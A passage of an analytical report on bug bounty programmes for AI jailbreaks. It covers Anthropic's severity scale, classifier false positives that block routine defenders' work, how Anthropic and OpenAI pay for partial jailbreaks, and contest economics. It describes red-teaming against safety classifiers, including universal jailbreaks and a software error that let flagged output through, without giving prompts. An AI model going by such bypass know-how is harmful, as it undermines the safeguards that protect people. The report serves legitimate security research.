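Moussouris was right about the drawbacks. Anthropic concedes that false positives rose during routine coding and debugging, but gives no figure. The Decoder notes that even before the change, users had complained that Fable 5 was too restrictive. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, Moussouris objects that coding and debugging are defenders' daily work, and that most organisations will never qualify for the less restricted Mythos 5. The Resilient Cyber article describes triggering the classifiers merely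 by asking Fable 5 for recent research on jailbreaks.

When the classifier blocks a request, Fable 5 passes it to Opus 4.8, one of the models that found the same flaws in Anthropic's tests. An attacker who tries the Amazon technique may therefore still get a model that can find them, while a defender with a harder problem loses the better model. The new classifier seems to have added very little security against the technique as the researchers used it. It may have helped more against attackers who would have used the same request to look for harder flaws, but nobody has published evidence on that. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

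### Comparison with CVSS

Anthropic takes the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) as its model for a shared standard. Security teams have used CVSS for nearly two decades to rate software flaws from 0 to 10. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* (2023) divides the CVSS measures into four groups: Base, Threat, Environmental and Supplemental. The Base group covers qualities of a flaw that stay the same over time and across users' systems. The other groups cover circumstances that can change, such as whether attackers are already exploiting the flaw.

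CJS adds up four scores, some of which are more likely to change over time than others. Breadth depends mostly on the technique itself, but capability gain can fall when a rival company releases a new model, and discoverability can rise overnight when someone posts the technique online. Two graders working six months apart could correctly give the same jailbreak different levels. A CJS level therefore means little without a date, and would be more useful if the grader published the four scores beside it.

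Resilient Cyber expects CJS to inherit the problems of CVSS, and cites research finding that choosing which flaws to fix by CVSS severity alone is no better than choosing at random. The US cybersecurity agency CISA has stopped using CVSS to set repair deadlines for federal agencies and adopted a decision procedure that gives more weight to circumstances. CJS also has no axis for where the model is running. The same technique is far more dangerous against an agent with access to a company's live systems than against a customer-service chatbot.

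Not everyone thinks capability gain should be decisive. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, from a bounty programme that Mozilla started, scores a technique partly on how easily an attacker can adapt it to other topics and how many models and vendors it affects, so breaking more models raises the score. CJS could do the opposite. If graders count rivals' jailbroken models among the attacker's existing tools, then the more models a technique breaks, the less the attacker gains from any one of them.

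The security researcher Chema Alonso prefers Anthropic's approach. In *Anthropic Cyber Jailbreak Bug Bounty & Severity Framework (Para Fable o "Mythos")* (El lado del mal, 2026), he observes that many papers test jailbreaks only on lists of blocked prompts, and he expects Anthropic's severity scale to make a jailbreak's real impact easier to see.

### Who does the grading

Resilient Cyber also objects that the companies being assessed would own the scale. It would prefer an owner such as OWASP, a non-profit that already has a draft scoring system for AI vulnerabilities in general, though the article's author discloses that he is a founding member of that project. Barton-Cooper and Gleave support CJS and want equivalents for other dangerous domains. But they point out that acknowledging a serious jailbreak hurts a developer's reputation, which gives the developer a reason to grade it low.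 They propose allowing appeals to an independent expert. The developer's leadership would have to approve any override, and the totals would be made public.

The rule that judgement can only raise a level gives only a little protection against under-grading, because the developer still assigns the four scores, and a zero for capability gain ends the process before the rule can have any effect.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Anthropic (Kumari, *Explained*), has since released a similar framework. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* reports that it scores jailbreaks from 0 to 3 on each of four axes. Capability gain and scope make up severity, and ease of deployment and ease of discovery make up likelihood. The baseline still moves, and the capability gain score sets both a minimum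 and a maximum for the other three.

The Forum stresses that a problem with a score of zero can still be harmful, but should be handled under ordinary policies and security ratings. It gives its top score for capability gain to a jailbreak that makes a model about as capable at cyberattacks as it would be without safeguards, which is close to the benchmark in rubric grading. To get the top score for scope, a technique must work in at least two unrelated categories of attack without redesign.

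A common framework would spare researchers from translating between each company's grades. It does not resolve the complaint about ownership, because the Forum's members are the developers whose models it would cover. The Forum is taking comments on version 1.0 until 21 December and advises against relying on it in the meantime.

### Severity as a basis for pay

Anthropic designed the CJS scale to decide how fast to respond to a jailbreak, and says it will begin deploying mitigations immediately for the most severe ones. Its cyber programme for Fable 5 pays researchers nothing, but severity levels are an obvious basis for a pay schedule. Several features of CJS that make sense for setting urgency would work badly for setting pay.

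Discoverability is the clearest case of a severity axis that makes a poor basis for payment. A public technique is more urgent than a secret one, so it deserves a higher level. But suppose a programme scored every axis from 0 to 4 and paid $1,000 a point. A technique with 3 for capability gain, 2 for breadth and 3 for ease would earn $8,000 if the researcher kept it confidential, and $12,000 if the researcher posted it online first. The programme could forbid publication, but then findings from researchers who complied would score about the same on this axis. Paying for discoverability would also mean paying less for techniques that took months of specialist work to find. The Forum's version may be slightly better, because Tom's Hardware describes its low end in terms of the attacker's costs and access and does not mention whether the reporter kept the technique secret.

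Adding the axis scores also undervalues narrow findings. On the same assumptions, a confidential technique that gives expert-level help with a single vulnerability but takes many retries might score 4, 0, 1 and 0 and earn $5,000. A well-known trick that works everywhere but barely improves on public tools might score 1, 4, 4 and 4 and earn $13,000. A grader could choose to raise the narrow finding's level, but a researcher can't count on that. Paying by the point also conflicts with Anthropic's intention for each level to be several times more serious than the last. If "several" means four, a CJS-4 jailbreak is 64 times as serious as a CJS-1.

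The moving baseline creates a different problem, because Anthropic measures capability gain against the tools available at the time of assessment. If a researcher reports a technique in May, a rival releases a model in June that can do the same work without a jailbreak, and the developer reviews the report in July, the finding is rated CJS-0. The researcher loses the whole payment because of a delay that only the developer could control, and the developer saves money by being slow. A programme can avoid this by using the baseline from the day the report arrives to set the payment, and the current baseline to decide how urgently to act.

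Paying for capability gain could also encourage researchers to produce more dangerous material. The Amazon researchers were careful to test Fable 5 on known and planted flaws, which is partly why their results showed no gain over other models. To earn a higher score, they would have had to make the model find or exploit something new. Paying for ease of weaponization creates a similar incentive. Alonso says this axis measures whether someone can automate the technique and turn it into an application, and a researcher could prove this by building one. A programme that pays by severity would do better to accept harmless demonstrations and have its own staff try the technique on hard targets.

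## How current programmes pay for partial findings

Anthropic and OpenAI both set their jailbreak payments mainly by how many harmful questions a technique gets a model to answer, and neither company's published terms tie a specific sum to a severity level. They differ most in what they promise a researcher whose technique works on only some of the questions. OpenAI offers a large prize for a complete break and decides case by case whether to pay for anything less. Anthropic's main programme pays on a sliding scale. Each company also runs a programme that pays nothing for ordinary jailbreaks.

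### OpenAI's top prize and smaller awards

On 17 July 2025, OpenAI announced a biology bounty for ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that carries out tasks for users. OpenAI's *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) offers $25,000 to the first researcher to get answers to all ten of the company's biology and chemistry questions with a single prompt, starting from a clean chat. The first team to get all ten answers with several prompts would receive $10,000. The terms add that "smaller awards may be granted for partial wins at our discretion".

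The $10,000 prize paid a fixed amount for one kind of partial finding, a set of several prompts that together cover ten questions. These prompts give an attacker ten answers, but possibly none of them would work on an eleventh question.

The bounty for GPT-5 that September kept the same sums. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) added the condition that the prompt work "without prompting moderation", which presumably means without triggering the company's moderation system. A prompt could therefore get all ten answers and still miss the prize because a monitor flagged it. That attack is a finding by the definitions used here, since the harmful output reached the researcher, but under OpenAI's terms it is at best a partial win.

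In April 2026, OpenAI opened a round for GPT-5.5, limited to the model's use in Codex Desktop. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) cuts the challenge to five questions, keeps the $25,000 prize for a complete break and drops the $10,000 prize, which was the only fixed payment for an incomplete one. The listing gives awards as "$0.00 to $25,000.00". On 9 July, OpenAI (2026) turned this round into an ongoing private programme and doubled the prize to $50,000 for GPT-5.5 and its successor, GPT-5.6. The sentence about smaller awards is the same in all four announcements, which span a year.

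Cutting the number of questions from ten to five may have made the main prize easier to win. A technique with an independent 80% chance of working on each question would work on all ten about 11% of the time and on all five about 33% of the time. But the five questions may be harder than the old ten, and a technique that works on one question is more likely to work on the others, so the true difference could be much smaller.

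None of the announcements defines a partial win or gives an amount for one. A single prompt that gets answers to nine of ten questions could qualify as a universal jailbreak in Sharma and colleagues' sense, because it works on the great majority of them. Under OpenAI's terms, the company would decide how much to pay for it and could pay nothing. The 2025 and April 2026 terms reserve the main prize for the first success, so a researcher who cleared every question a day after the first success would also have depended on OpenAI's discretion.

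Discretion lets a developer refuse findings that satisfy a scoring rule but would help nobody, such as the answers about a toxin that did well on Anthropic's rubric. It also lets the developer pay generously for an original technique that answers only two questions. But it means researchers can't estimate what they would earn when deciding whether to spend another week on the challenge. A list of past awards would help them, but OpenAI's announcements don't include one. Participants can't easily supply it either, because the 2025 and April 2026 terms put all findings and communications under a non-disclosure agreement.

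### Anthropic's first campaign

In August 2024, Anthropic announced a bounty campaign to test an unreleased safeguard system, offering up to $15,000 for a new universal jailbreak. It was already running an invitation-only bounty for safety problems in its released models. According to Axios, researchers had until 16 August to apply to the new campaign and would hear back in the autumn.

About 800 people applied. Anthropic had Claude 3 Opus score their written answers for effort, skill and ethics, and invited 405 participants in all. Sharma and colleagues estimate that 183 of them were active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and the classifiers blocked them at least three times. The campaign paid up to $15,000 per report, depending on how many of the ten questions it answered. An answer counted if it had at least half the detail of one from a model without safeguards.

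The team estimated from usage logs and a survey that participants had put in 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417. Participants submitted 113 reports, and the team set aside 28 because they were invalid, attacked the wrong domain or had been replaced by a resubmission. No report answered all ten questions, even at half detail. Nine reports answered more than six at half detail, but no participant answered more than six at full detail.

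The prototype classifiers these participants faced were unusually strict. They refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, far too much for any commercial product. The results are therefore a poor guide to how many partial findings a bounty on a released model would have to pay for.

Anthropic paid out $95,000 through a programme advertised as a search for universal jailbreaks. Almost $3,000 of that went on the survey, at $50 per response, which leaves about $92,000 for jailbreaks. Since no valid report was complete, this money must have gone to partial findings, unless Anthropic also paid for the apparent universal jailbreak that turned out to depend on a software error.

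The average payment was small compared with the advertised maximum. The $92,000 works out to about $1,080 for each of the 85 remaining reports, or about $500 for each active participant. Participants earned roughly $20 an hour on the central estimate of hours, but the true figure may be higher because the estimate relies on self-reported hours, which Sharma and colleagues think may be too high. Payments probably varied widely between people, because many reports must have earned little or nothing.

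If Anthropic had paid in proportion to the number of questions answered, at $1,500 each, the nine reports that answered at least seven would have earned at least $94,500 in total. That is more than Anthropic spent on all the reports together. So either the payments rose more steeply than the number of answers, or Anthropic did not pay all nine in full. It may, for instance, have treated some as duplicates, since it had asked for new techniques.

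Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that, under these terms, participants had no financial reason to improve an answer once it reached half detail, because it already qualified for payment. The team thought participants might have found more powerful attacks if it had offered enough money for them.

### How Anthropic changed the schedule

In May 2025, Anthropic (2025) opened a second invitation-only campaign, offering up to $25,000 for a verified universal jailbreak of an updated classifier system on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The campaign ended on 18 May, and four days later the participants moved to a new programme covering Claude Opus 4.

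*Constitutional Classifiers++* reports that Anthropic used eight questions in these later campaigns and continued to scale the bounty by the number answered, with a maximum between $25,000 and $35,000 depending on the campaign. For tests of its two newest systems, Anthropic then set the maximum at $35,000, raised the payment for universal jailbreaks, and lowered it for attacks that answered fewer questions.

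Anthropic hasn't published the amount for each number of answers, but invented figures can illustrate the effect of such a change. Suppose the maximum for eight questions is $24,000. A schedule proportional to the number of answers pays $18,000 for six and $6,000 for two. A schedule proportional to the square of that number pays $13,500 for six and $1,500 for two. Both pay the full $24,000 for eight answers, but the second pays three-quarters less for two. Such a change affects which findings are worth a researcher's time to look for.

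The revised terms also reward detail by multiplying the payment by 1.05 for each additional strong pass (at least 75% of the benchmark). The paper doesn't specify how several multipliers combine. If they compound, eight strong passes multiply the payment by 1.05⁸, or about 1.48, though "additional" could mean that the first strong pass earns no bonus, which would make the factor 1.05⁷, or about 1.41. If Anthropic instead adds 5% of the original payment for each strong pass, eight give a factor of 1.40.

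It is also unclear whether the $35,000 maximum includes the bonus. If it does, and the multipliers compound, a researcher whose technique only just passes on all eight questions would earn about $23,700, and could add about $11,300 by improving every answer. If the maximum applies before the bonus, the highest possible payment would be about $51,700. Anthropic promises no more than $35,000 in its current public terms, which favours the first reading.

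The bonus for a partial finding is modest. The earlier example attack had six passes, two of them strong, so compounding would raise its payment by about 10%. Making the other four passes strong would raise the payment by a further 22%, which may be worth an afternoon's work but not a month's. An answer just below half the benchmark still earns nothing.

Besides changing the payments, Anthropic gave participants practice questions with their rubrics, which it found improved the reports. It also required them to document how they had developed each attack and how long it had taken. Earlier participants had received credits for using Anthropic's models, which in effect paid them even if they found nothing. Anthropic replaced the credits with free access to one designated version of the model, partly to prevent misuse. Some misuse evidently continued, because the paper's query counts exclude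 users whose requests the classifiers refused less than 5% of the time, on the grounds that they might not have been red-teaming.

Under the revised terms, participants found six high-risk vulnerabilities in the two systems, none of them classed as universal in the paper. Any money Anthropic paid for them was again for partial findings, though the paper gives no totals. Experts working outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks of one of the two systems, with substantial effort and automated tools, so the absence of universal jailbreaks among the bounty's findings did not prove that none existed.

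### Anthropic's current terms

Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) describes the standing programme as of March 2026. Anthropic pays up to $35,000 for each universal jailbreak that gets a model to answer a set of harmful biological questions that it shares only with accepted participants. It sets the amount on "a sliding scale based on an internal grading rubric", which measures how detailed and accurate the answers are. Unlike OpenAI's 2025 prizes, the rewards aren't limited to the first person to succeed, although each technique has to be new.

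These terms commit Anthropic to less than "sliding scale" might suggest. The company wants only jailbreaks that reveal substantial amounts of harmful information, and it decides what is substantial by its "sole criteria and discretion". The public terms give no minimum payment and no amount for a technique that answers, say, five questions, though accepted participants may receive more detail. As far as outsiders can tell, Anthropic differs from OpenAI mainly in having committed to a method of grading partial findings. Both companies keep the final decision on payment.

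The reference to accuracy is also new, since the rubric method that Sharma and colleagues published deducts nothing for mistakes. If Anthropic now grades accuracy separately, a long answer with a serious error should earn less than it would have in 2024. Anthropic hasn't published the current rubric, so outsiders can't check this.

Some findings could fit either the jailbreak programme or Anthropic's separate channel for security flaws, which takes technical vulnerabilities, including misconfigured systems. One example is the software error in the first campaign that let through text the classifier had already flagged. The choice of channel could affect what the researcher earns, because the security bounty rewards only reports with enough detail to reproduce the problem, while the jailbreak programme grades the model's answers.

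Anthropic lists the reporting of jailbreaks that are already public among the programme's aims, but it offers the $35,000 only for new ones. Someone who finds a working technique on a forum and reports it may help the company considerably, but the public terms don't make clear whether they would be paid.

### The public challenge of February 2025

Anthropic also ran an open contest from 3 to 10 February 2025, in which the public could attack a demonstration version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet through eight levels, each with one question about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. According to HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*, the first participant to pass all eight levels with different jailbreaks would win $10,000, and the first to do so with a single universal jailbreak would win $20,000.

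HackerOne, which ran the contest with Anthropic, reports more than 300,000 chat interactions from 339 participants. Anthropic says these were only the people who got past the first question. Four teams passed all eight levels and shared $55,000. One team used a universal jailbreak, one used a "borderline-universal" jailbreak, and the other two used several individual jailbreaks.

The two advertised prizes add up to $30,000, so Anthropic paid $25,000 more than its rules required. HackerOne doesn't break down the total, but if the team with the clear universal jailbreak received the advertised $20,000, the other three shared $35,000, and most of the money went to findings that fell short of the contest's main target. The borderline case helps to explain why a developer might pay more than its rules require. A strict reading would have treated the borderline team the same as one that needed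 a different trick for every level, although the borderline team's technique was probably much closer to universal.

But Anthropic was this generous only to teams that had finished. The rules had no prize for passing seven levels, and HackerOne reports no payment to anyone outside the four teams. A participant who found one technique that worked on seven questions won nothing, while a team that cleared all eight with eight unrelated tricks could win $10,000. The seven-level technique might well have been more dangerous, because an attacker could keep using it on new questions.

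Fixed prizes are easy to administer. Hundreds of people took part in Anthropic's week-long challenge, but Anthropic had to settle rewards for only four teams. Under a sliding scale, it might have had to grade answers and calculate payments for hundreds of people, most of whom had passed only the easier levels.

### Programmes that pay nothing for jailbreaks

OpenAI launched its public Safety Bug Bounty on 25 March 2026. It pays for reports of problems such as hijacked agents, leaks of the company's proprietary information and ways around account restrictions. Jailbreaks are out of scope, and OpenAI refers people who find them to its private campaigns. The private campaigns it names cover only biological risk, so they exclude many partial findings too.

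The one exception is that OpenAI may consider a flaw outside its listed categories if it opens a direct path to user harm and there are "actionable, discrete remediation steps". Help Net Security's *Make OpenAI's models misbehave and earn a reward* (2026) takes this to mean that researchers should supply the steps. Few jailbreaks could qualify, because the exception requires the kind of discrete fix that OpenAI thought they lacked in 2023. A partial jailbreak might qualify if it depends on a particular fault in the surrounding software, but almost certainly not if it exploits a general weakness in the model. According to Help Net Security, OpenAI also excludes issues that are easy to find or already widely known.

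The same programme is more generous to some incomplete findings about agents. It requires a success rate of at least 50% only when planted text hijacks the agent, so a researcher who shows another kind of plausible and material harm may earn a reward even if the failure is rare. The programme pays nothing for getting a chatbot to answer nine dangerous questions.

Anthropic's programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 accepts partial findings but does not pay for them. Anthropic announced it on 30 June 2026, and Quartz (2026) reported the plan the next day. Researchers submit possible jailbreaks through HackerOne, and Anthropic reviews them. Neither of Anthropic's two posts on the programme mentions a reward, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe it as unpaid. However, Chema Alonso calls it a bug bounty in El lado del mal and describes HackerOne as a place where researchers receive rewards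 for their reports.

A critical cyber jailbreak therefore earns its finder nothing from Anthropic, while a biological one can earn $35,000. Anthropic doesn't explain why it doesn't pay for cyber jailbreaks, but the number of claims may be one reason. It expects researchers to find many minor jailbreaks of Fable 5, and the model's wide safety margin adds to their number. Paying for every report could be expensive without revealing much.

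Other large developers offer even less. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from any vulnerability programmes they have, so neither partial nor complete jailbreaks earn a reward there.

### The schedules compared

Under these rules, the same finding can earn very different amounts. A single technique that gets answers to all but one of the questions would earn a discretionary sum from OpenAI and a substantial share of the maximum in Anthropic's first campaign, but it would have won nothing in the February challenge. Several techniques that together get answers to every question could have won $10,000 in that challenge or in OpenAI's 2025 bounties, but OpenAI's 2026 programmes set no fixed price for them. None of the published terms offers anything for a near miss, and an attempt that gets no answers would score zero on any scale that counts answers.

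| Programme | Top payment | Payment for partial findings | Published payouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first campaign (announced August 2024) | $15,000 per report | Scaled by number of questions answered | $95,000, including almost $3,000 for a survey |
| Anthropic and HackerOne, public challenge (February 2025) | $20,000 for the first universal jailbreak | $10,000 for the first to clear all eight levels with several jailbreaks | $55,000 to four teams |
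| Anthropic, later campaigns | $25,000 to $35,000 | Scaled by questions answered; later, less for narrow attacks and a bonus for detail | No total given |
| Anthropic, standing programme (March 2026) | $35,000 | Sliding scale, at Anthropic's discretion | No total given |
| OpenAI, ChatGPT agent and GPT-5 (July and September 2025) | $25,000 for the first single prompt to clear ten questions | $10,000 for the first team to clear all ten with several prompts; otherwise discretionary | No total given |
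| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | $25,000 for the first single prompt to clear five questions | Discretionary | No total given |
| OpenAI, ongoing biology programme (July 2026) | $50,000 | Discretionary | No total given |
| OpenAI, Safety Bug Bounty (March 2026) | Jailbreaks out of scope | Rare exceptions, case by case | No total given |
| Anthropic, cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 (announced June 2026) | None | None | Not applicable |

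## What partial payment does to researchers' effort

Partial awards help a developer only if they draw out more useful work than they displace, which is the second premise in the case for paying. They might lead someone close to a complete break to take a smaller sum and stop. They also affect researchers' earlier decisions about whether to take part and what kind of failure to look for.

No AI developer appears to have published a trial that changed only the award for partial findings, so the evidence is indirect. It comes from economic theory and bug bounties for ordinary software.

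### Deciding whether to take part

Suppose a researcher values 40 hours of work at $2,000 and thinks that much work has a 5% chance of producing a complete break and a 40% chance of producing a partial finding. If the programme pays $25,000 for a complete break and nothing for a partial finding, the attempt is worth $1,250 on average, so the researcher doesn't make it. Paying $2,000 for a partial finding adds $800 to the average, and the new total of $2,050 makes the attempt just worthwhile.

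The developer could get about the same result, at about the same average cost, by raising the main prize to $40,000, but researchers would bear more risk. With only a main prize, 95% of such attempts earn nothing, compared with 55% when there is also a partial award. That matters to anyone who depends on the income. In *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?*, Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2016) compare bounty hunting to the St Petersburg lottery, a game with unlimited expected winnings that very few people want to play.

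A partial award motivates researchers much less if the developer can choose whether to pay it. If a researcher sees only a one-in-four chance that the company will pay for a partial finding, the $2,000 award adds $200 instead of $800 to the expected value of an attempt, and the attempt is no longer worthwhile. OpenAI's private biology programmes offer partial awards at the company's discretion. Its public Safety Bug Bounty accepts "partial or probabilistic exploits" if their impact is high and the researcher can show they aren't flukes. But according to *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, that programme had rewarded only six findings, and its recent average payout was the $250 minimum. The post suggests that developers publish examples of accepted and rejected reports, with the sums paid.

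Larger top prizes don't necessarily attract more people. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025) examines what happened when Google raised its rewards in July 2024. The maximum for flaws in its most sensitive systems went from $31,337 to $101,010, while rewards in the lowest tier stayed the same. The data cover 957 distinct bugs reported by 487 researchers in the 18 months before the change and the six months from July. The number of newcomers each month hardly changed, but a small group of those who joined after the increase were unusually productive.

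Wang and colleagues explain this by distinguishing professionals, who look for bugs where the pay is best, from people who come across a bug while using a product. The second group needs enough money to make a report worth writing, but more money than that has little effect on them. If this is right, a modest and dependable partial award might bring in more casual finders than doubling the top prize. The Google data don't test this directly.

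Programmes also lose researchers as they age. Maillart and colleagues studied 35 public programmes on HackerOne and found that discoveries fell roughly in proportion to t^−0.4, where t is the time since launch. At that rate, a programme in its 32nd week produces about a quarter as many discoveries as in its first. Later bugs earned more on average, but not enough to make up for the lower chance of finding one, so researchers moved to newer programmes. A standing jailbreak bounty probably faces the same decline unless the developer keeps changing the target, for example by releasing a new model or classifier.

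### Submitting now or carrying on

Now suppose the researcher has a partial finding worth b = $2,000. The full prize is B = $25,000, another 40 hours would cost c = $2,000, and q is the chance that those hours complete the break. Stopping now earns b. Carrying on earns B with probability q and otherwise leaves the researcher with the old finding, which is still worth b. The expected payoff from carrying on is therefore qB + (1 − q)b − c, and this exceeds b when

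q(B − b) > c.

With these figures, q must exceed 2,000/23,000, or 8.7%. If the partial award were $10,000, q would have to exceed 13.3%. With no partial award, the threshold would be 8%.

Waiting is riskier when another researcher might report the same technique first. Suppose there is a 20% chance of this happening during those 40 hours, and that the programme then pays the slower researcher nothing. Carrying on is now worthwhile only if q exceeds (c + 0.2b) / (0.8(B − b)).

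| Partial award | Chance of success needed, no rival | Chance needed, 20% risk from a rival |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.0% | 10.0% |
| $2,000 | 8.7% | 13.0% |
| $10,000 | 13.3% | 33.3% |

A small partial award therefore does little harm. Without rivals, a $2,000 award causes only researchers whose chance of success is between 8% and 8.7% to stop working, and more than nine in ten of them would have failed. Researchers with a chance below 8% would have given up even without the award, and it gives them a reason to report what they have. A large award is a problem mainly when rivals are close, because it can then cause someone with a one-in-three chance of a complete break to stop.

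Real chances of success are hard to estimate, but *Constitutional Classifiers++* gives some indication. Against the two older systems it describes, 15 attacks answered at least six of the eight questions, and five of those answered all eight with at least half the benchmark's detail. If a researcher with six answers has roughly a one-in-three chance of getting the rest, stopping would be attractive only if the partial award were large and a rival were likely. The comparison is rough, since the attacks that stopped at six or seven may have had no prospect of going further. Forty hours is a plausible amount of work, since four of the complete attacks took an average of 27 hours by the researchers' own estimates, and the fifth took 100.

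The threshold depends on the gap between the partial award, b, and the full prize. If the programme lets researchers keep the partial award on top of the full prize, the gap is $25,000 and the threshold is 8% whatever the size of b. This is the same as raising the full prize by b, so a partial award of $10,000 costs the developer an extra $10,000 per complete break.

On a sliding scale, the gap can be much smaller. In the earlier example with a $24,000 maximum, a proportional schedule pays $18,000 for six answers out of eight. The last two add only $6,000, so spending $2,000 on them makes sense only if the chance of getting both exceeds 33%. (This ignores the possibility of getting just one.) Paying in proportion to the square of the number of answers raises the gain from the last two to $10,500 and lowers the threshold to 19%. Anthropic's later move towards rewarding universal jailbreaks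 should have had a similar effect.

This analysis assumes that researchers can judge their own chances, which overconfident people do badly. Automated tools may matter more. If an AI agent cuts the cost of the remaining work from $2,000 to $200, the thresholds for a researcher without rivals fall to 0.9% for the smaller award and 1.3% for the larger one. Almost nobody would then stop early to claim a partial award, but weak reports would also become much cheaper to produce.

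### One prize or several

Benny Moldovanu and Aner Sela gave the standard analysis of how to divide a prize fund in *The Optimal Allocation of Prizes in Contests* (2001). They assume that contestants are indifferent to risk, know their own ability but not their rivals', and spend their effort whether or not they win. If each extra unit of effort is no harder than the last, a single prize produces the most total effort. If each extra unit is harder than the last, several prizes can produce more.

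Red-teaming is probably closer to the second case, since a tenth evening on the same problem is harder to spare than the first. But contestants in their model compete on rank, while most jailbreak bounties pay for meeting a set standard. Total effort is also a poor measure of what a developer wants, because a thousand hours spent on the same failed approach are worth very little.

*Contests for Experimentation* (Halac, Kartik and Liu, 2016) is closer to a jailbreak researcher's situation, because its contestants don't know whether success is possible. They learn from their own failures and, if the organiser publishes results, from their rivals' failures too. The organiser chooses how to share the prize and what to disclose to maximise the chance of at least one success.

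For example, suppose two contestants compete for a $40 prize, each attempt costs $6, and there is initially an 80% chance that the goal is possible. If it is possible, each attempt has a 70% chance of success.

1. If the first success takes everything and the organiser publishes all results, two contestants who both fail in the first round lower their estimate that the goal is possible from 80% to 26%. A second attempt is worth $4.82 on average, so both give up.
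2. If the organiser hides the results but still gives everything to the first success, a contestant who failed has to worry that the prize has already gone. A second attempt is worth only $2.98.
3. If the organiser hides the results and divides the prize equally among all who succeed, the possibility that a rival has succeeded becomes encouraging. It would mean that the goal is possible and that half the prize is still available. A second attempt is worth $8.32, and both contestants try again.

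OpenAI's 2025 and April 2026 bounties, with their first-success prizes and non-disclosure agreements, look most like the second arrangement. Unless OpenAI told participants when someone had won, each had reason to fear that the prize was already taken. Anthropic's standing programme avoids much of this problem because it can pay every researcher with a new technique.

*Experimenting with Contests for Experimentation* (Deck and Kimbrough, 2017) tested the theory on 56 volunteers at a laboratory in Alaska. With the same stakes as in the example above, subjects chose between keeping $6 and drawing a chip from a bag that might contain winning chips. Hidden results with a shared prize encouraged the most attempts, which is consistent with the theory. Hidden results also encouraged more attempts than public ones when the first success won the whole prize, which the theory did not predict. The subjects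 were mostly undergraduates making quick choices for small sums, so the experiment is weak evidence about professionals who spend weeks on a problem.

Neither work covers partial findings. Halac and colleagues treat success as all or nothing and assume the organiser gains nothing from a second success, whereas a developer can learn from several different jailbreaks. Their analysis supports sharing the prize for complete breaks, but it can't be used to set the payment for seven answers out of eight. It also suggests caution about announcing partial results. If other participants learned that someone had seven answers, they would infer that a complete break is probably possible, but if only the first success pays, they would also infer that they are likely to lose.

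### What researchers look for

A pay schedule also affects which tasks people put effort into. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analyse this general problem in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), where a worker divides limited attention between several tasks and the employer can measure some of them much better than others. If the measurable tasks are strongly rewarded, the worker gives the rest less attention. A standard example is a teacher who earns a bonus for test scores and spends less time encouraging curiosity or clear thinking. If the neglected tasks matter enough, the employer may do better with weaker rewards or a fixed wage.

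Jailbreak bounties fit this description well. Developers can count the questions a technique answers, but they can't easily measure how well a researcher has explained why it works or whether the weakness is new. The long answers that exploited Anthropic's first rubric are one example of researchers directing their effort toward what is measured. Equal payment for each question also encourages researchers to choose the easiest ones, because they earn the same amount for less work. In that same campaign, far more reports answered the easiest question than the hardest. A developer that wants help with hard questions could pay more for them, but this would reveal, or at least hint at, which ones it considers hard.

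In the Google data, researchers seem to respond to relative prices. After the increase, the average payment per bug rose by 177%, while the number of bugs rose by only 37%, from about 35 a month to 48. Wang and colleagues estimate the elasticity, the percentage change in bugs divided by the percentage change in pay, at about 0.2. The elasticity was 1.34 for reports that Google's reviewers marked as exceptional, which rose from 1.5 to 4.7 a month, and 7.24 for the most sensitive systems, known as Tier 0.

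The Tier 0 figure is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.2 to 32.4, because there were so few bugs. The reported changes imply about six in the 18 months before the increase and 20 in the six months after it. Mid-tier (Tier 2) bugs fell from about 29% of the total to 14%, or from roughly ten a month to seven. Some of the extra work on top-tier bugs therefore seems to have come from researchers who would otherwise have looked for mid-tier ones.

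Wang and colleagues are careful about cause and effect. The immediate jump in Tier 0 bugs after the change was statistically significant, but the jump in all bugs was not. Google also launched a separate programme for cloud products in October 2024. When Wang and colleagues removed cloud bugs from the data, the overall increase disappeared, but the increase in high-value bugs remained.

Raising a bounty's top prize can pull effort away from moderate findings, so narrowing the gap by raising only the awards for partial jailbreaks might pull effort back towards them. Whether the shift away from moderate findings is bad depends on what they contain. A bounty that pays little for narrow attacks may get fewer narrow but severe ones that graders would want to know about immediately.

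### The cost of worthless reports

Paying for findings also attracts reports from people who haven't found anything. The best-documented case is curl, a free and widely used program for transferring data over the internet. Its bounty began in 2019 and had paid more than $90,000 for 81 genuine vulnerabilities when Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, wrote *Death by a thousand slops* (2025). By early July 2025, only about 5% of that year's reports had proved genuine, and about 20% were "AI slop", his term for machine-written reports of problems that don't exist.

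Three or four people each spent between 30 minutes and three hours on every report. At a 5% success rate, that is 30 to 240 hours of work for every genuine vulnerability. At $50 an hour, this work would cost $1,500 to $12,000, compared with an average award of about $1,100, so the bounty payments may have been the smaller part of the programme's cost.

Stenberg tried several remedies before the project ended its bounty at the end of January 2026. According to LWN, a news site that covers free software, he required reporters to declare whether they had used AI, which worked for three or four reports before people stopped admitting it. Banned users could open a new account the next day. Public shaming helped a little.

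In April 2026, Stenberg reported in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that slop had stopped being a problem. Reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate, nearly all of them with signs of AI assistance, and 15–16% described real vulnerabilities. In *The pressure*, Willison (2026) quotes him as saying that by late May the project was getting more than one report a day and the work was affecting his life at home.

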